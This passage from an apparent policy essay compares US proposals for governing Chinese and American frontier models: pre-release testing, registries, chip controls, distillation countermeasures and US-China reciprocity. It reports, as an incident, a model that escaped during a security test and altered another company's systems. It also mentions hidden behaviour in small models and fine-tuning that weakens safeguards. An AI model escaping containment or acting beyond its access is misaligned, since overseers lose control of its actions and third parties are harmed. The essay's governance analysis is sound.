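Nationality matters again when someone has to enforce a rule against such conduct. Anthropic can sue an American company for breaking its terms, but against Moonshot the government has to consider sanctions or limits on chips. The closed services can do the most, by detecting a campaign while it is under way, but even that is hard. If a heavy business customer uses two million tokens a day, a lab could collect 10 billion tokens of answers in five days through a thousand accounts that each look like such a customer. The provider would have to notice that the accounts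 were connected, which is easier if providers share information about suspicious payments and addresses.

Success would also come too late for models that labs have already trained, such as Kimi K3.

### Five models

The next table applies the proposals to five models. Four exist or have been announced, and the fifth is the secret military model that worries Amodei. Each entry assumes that the proposal is in force in the United States.

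| Model | Mandatory testing | Tiered release | Chip controls | Distillation measures | Ban on business use of Chinese weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak Chinese open model (Qwen 3.8-27B) | Exempt | Free to publish | Little effect | Little effect | Businesses lose it |
| Highly capable Chinese open model (GLM-5.3) | Covered, but its developer can publish untested | Needs the developer's or Beijing's consent | May delay its successor | May weaken its successor | Businesses lose it, attackers keep it |
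| Highly capable US open model (Meta's Muse Spark 1.2) | Test before release | Conditions on publication | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Highly capable US closed model (Claude Opus 5.5) | Test before release | Weights stay closed | No effect | Harder to copy | No effect |
| Secret Chinese military model | No effect | No effect | May delay or weaken it | May weaken it | No effect |

The ban is the only proposal that would have much effect on the weak Chinese model, yet this is the case where misuse gives the least reason for a ban. Exempting such a model from testing still carries a risk because small models can also have hidden behaviour, and a buyer in a sensitive field would need a separate rule to address that.

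Meta's Muse Spark models show why testing requirements should not depend on whether a developer plans to release the weights. In Tech Policy Press, Mark MacCarthy recounts that an outside tester's mistake let the closed Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet during a security test, and the model altered another company's systems. In August, Meta was planning to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy argues that it makes no sense for this plan to exempt the newer model from the tests its predecessor needed. US regulators also have the most to gain from testing a model like this, because they can regulate its developer and copies of the weights have not yet spread.

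Testing and tiers do nothing about the secret military model, since nobody will submit or publish it. Only the chip and distillation measures can limit it, and they can do so even if those enforcing them don't know the model exists. Their effect depends on how much computing power the army can get from domestic chips, smuggled chips and those it already owns.

GLM-5.3 is the hardest case. Every proposal either depends on others' cooperation or affects only the next model. Its developer, Zhipu, is already on the Entity List, and the model's weights are on computers around the world.

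### Publishing without a test

The main objection to rules that put capability first is that a lab in Beijing can finish a dangerous model, skip the American test and upload the weights. The US could not punish anyone responsible, and the model would be as available as if the law did not exist.

Supporters of testing can reply that the lab wants access to the American market, though some labs want it more than others. Moonshot could lose income if the large American hosts that need its agreement can't offer an untested model. But a developer that the Chinese state supports, or that publishes mainly for prestige, could ignore the threat of losing that access.

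A government can also put the duty on American hosts. Thomas would forbid cloud companies, resellers and businesses from deploying a foreign model that had not met domestic requirements. A government supervisor would test open-weight models at public expense and keep a registry of those it cleared. A business could use only a registered open-weight model, and would have to attest, under penalty, that it had not fine-tuned the model to weaken its safeguards or make it more dangerous. He expects this to work better on businesses than on individuals, and argues that businesses account for most of the use.

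The registry is the most practical answer to the objection, but it has drawbacks. Harmless-looking fine-tuning can weaken safeguards without anyone noticing, so the attestation should cover what a company intended and what it checked. Otherwise, honest companies will sign false attestations. Testing would also delay access to new models. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about two months after GLM-5.2. If each test took 30 days, American companies would have to wait until a model had been the newest version for about half its time in that position, while a competitor in Brazil could use it from the start.

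The registry also can't keep a failed model away from attackers. MacCarthy compares a ban with gun control, which reduces violence even though some criminals stay armed. He argues that people need a platform like Hugging Face or a cloud company like Amazon to get or run a dangerous model, and that a US ban can reach both. The comparison works well for ordinary users, who would mostly obey. It is weaker for determined users, because one copy of a file on a Chinese website can supply everybody, while each gun has to be made and delivered. Very large models do need rented hardware, but the provider may be in another country. MacCarthy himself sees offshore facilities as the real enforcement problem.

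Even so, testing a model has some value when the government cannot stop its release, because the results warn defenders. If the British and American tests of Kimi K3 had shown that it could break into hospital computer systems, hospitals would have had a few days to prepare before the weights were released. Testers need only the weights or access to a service that runs the model, not the developer's cooperation.

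Chip controls also offer some leverage. BIS reviews applications for remote computing case by case, so it could in principle require a Chinese customer to have its models tested as a condition of a licence. This would work only on labs that need the licence and accept the condition. It would also conflict with the purpose of the controls, because the government would be helping a Chinese lab train a stronger model in exchange for having it tested.

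The remaining option is agreement with China. Amodei thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because an engineered pandemic would harm China too. MacCarthy would extend cooperation to cyberattacks and loss of human control. He wants the United States to make testing a condition of market access for every model, so that it has something to offer in talks. He argues that by leaving open models out of its own reviews, Washington gives up that leverage without getting anything in return. Thomas reports that Google, in its proposal, looks towards reciprocity, in which each country tests its own companies' models and recognises the other's approvals.

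Neither government would readily trust the other's approval of a model with military uses. Open weights help in one respect, because American testers could download a model that Beijing had approved and repeat the tests. If the results differed, the United States would know not to rely on Beijing's next approval, but only after the model's release. For closed models, the two countries would need to give each other's testers access, and Thomas points out that foreign nationals can't get the security clearances that sensitive tests require.

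A different response is to give companies better alternatives. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. A tested American model of similar quality and price would draw businesses away from an untested one without anyone having to police them. It would not attract hackers, who prefer models with fewer safeguards.

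### Does testing favour large companies?

Critics of the testing proposals suspect that the leading labs want rules only they can afford. Hassabis answers that models from startups and universities would stay exempt as long as they were below the frontier. Thomas adds that taking part would cost very little compared with training a frontier model. If a review cost $5 million and the training run $500 million, the review would add 1% to the cost.

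Review costs more relative to development for a company that starts from someone else's weights. Hassabis's threshold applies to the model's scores, so a startup that spent $200,000 fine-tuning Kimi K3.1 Pro could end up with a frontier model and a review that cost 25 times as much as the fine-tuning. This could happen with thousands of derivative models. A regulator can avoid most of this by testing the base model once and then reviewing only changes that add a dangerous skill. Thomas's registry works roughly this way, with the attestation replacing a new test.

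The proposals also differ on who should pay for the tests. Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. They would let labs pay for shared testing equipment but keep industry money away from whoever defines "safe". Thomas would charge companies that sell computing power, so that no single lab could threaten to withdraw its funding. This would also raise money from the use of foreign models on American servers. But cloud companies would pass the charge on to their customers, so a startup with an exempt model would help pay for tests that its model doesn't have to take. At a hypothetical rate of 0.5%, a startup spending $2 million a year on computing would pay $10,000.

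The greater danger is probably in the choice of threshold and tests. An incumbent could argue for a threshold just low enough to catch its nearest rival, or for tests that suit its own safeguards. Thomas wants the AI body's board to have a public majority like that of FINRA, which has 12 public members and 10 from industry, and he wants the government, not the industry body, to set the threshold. Under his plan, foreign companies would have to obey the rules but would have no vote. That is normal for a national regulator, and Congress would hardly accept anything else. But Moonshot and the French developer Mistral would then face American tests that their American competitors had helped to write, and officials in Brussels or Tokyo might be slow to treat the body's verdicts as neutral. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments from the start.
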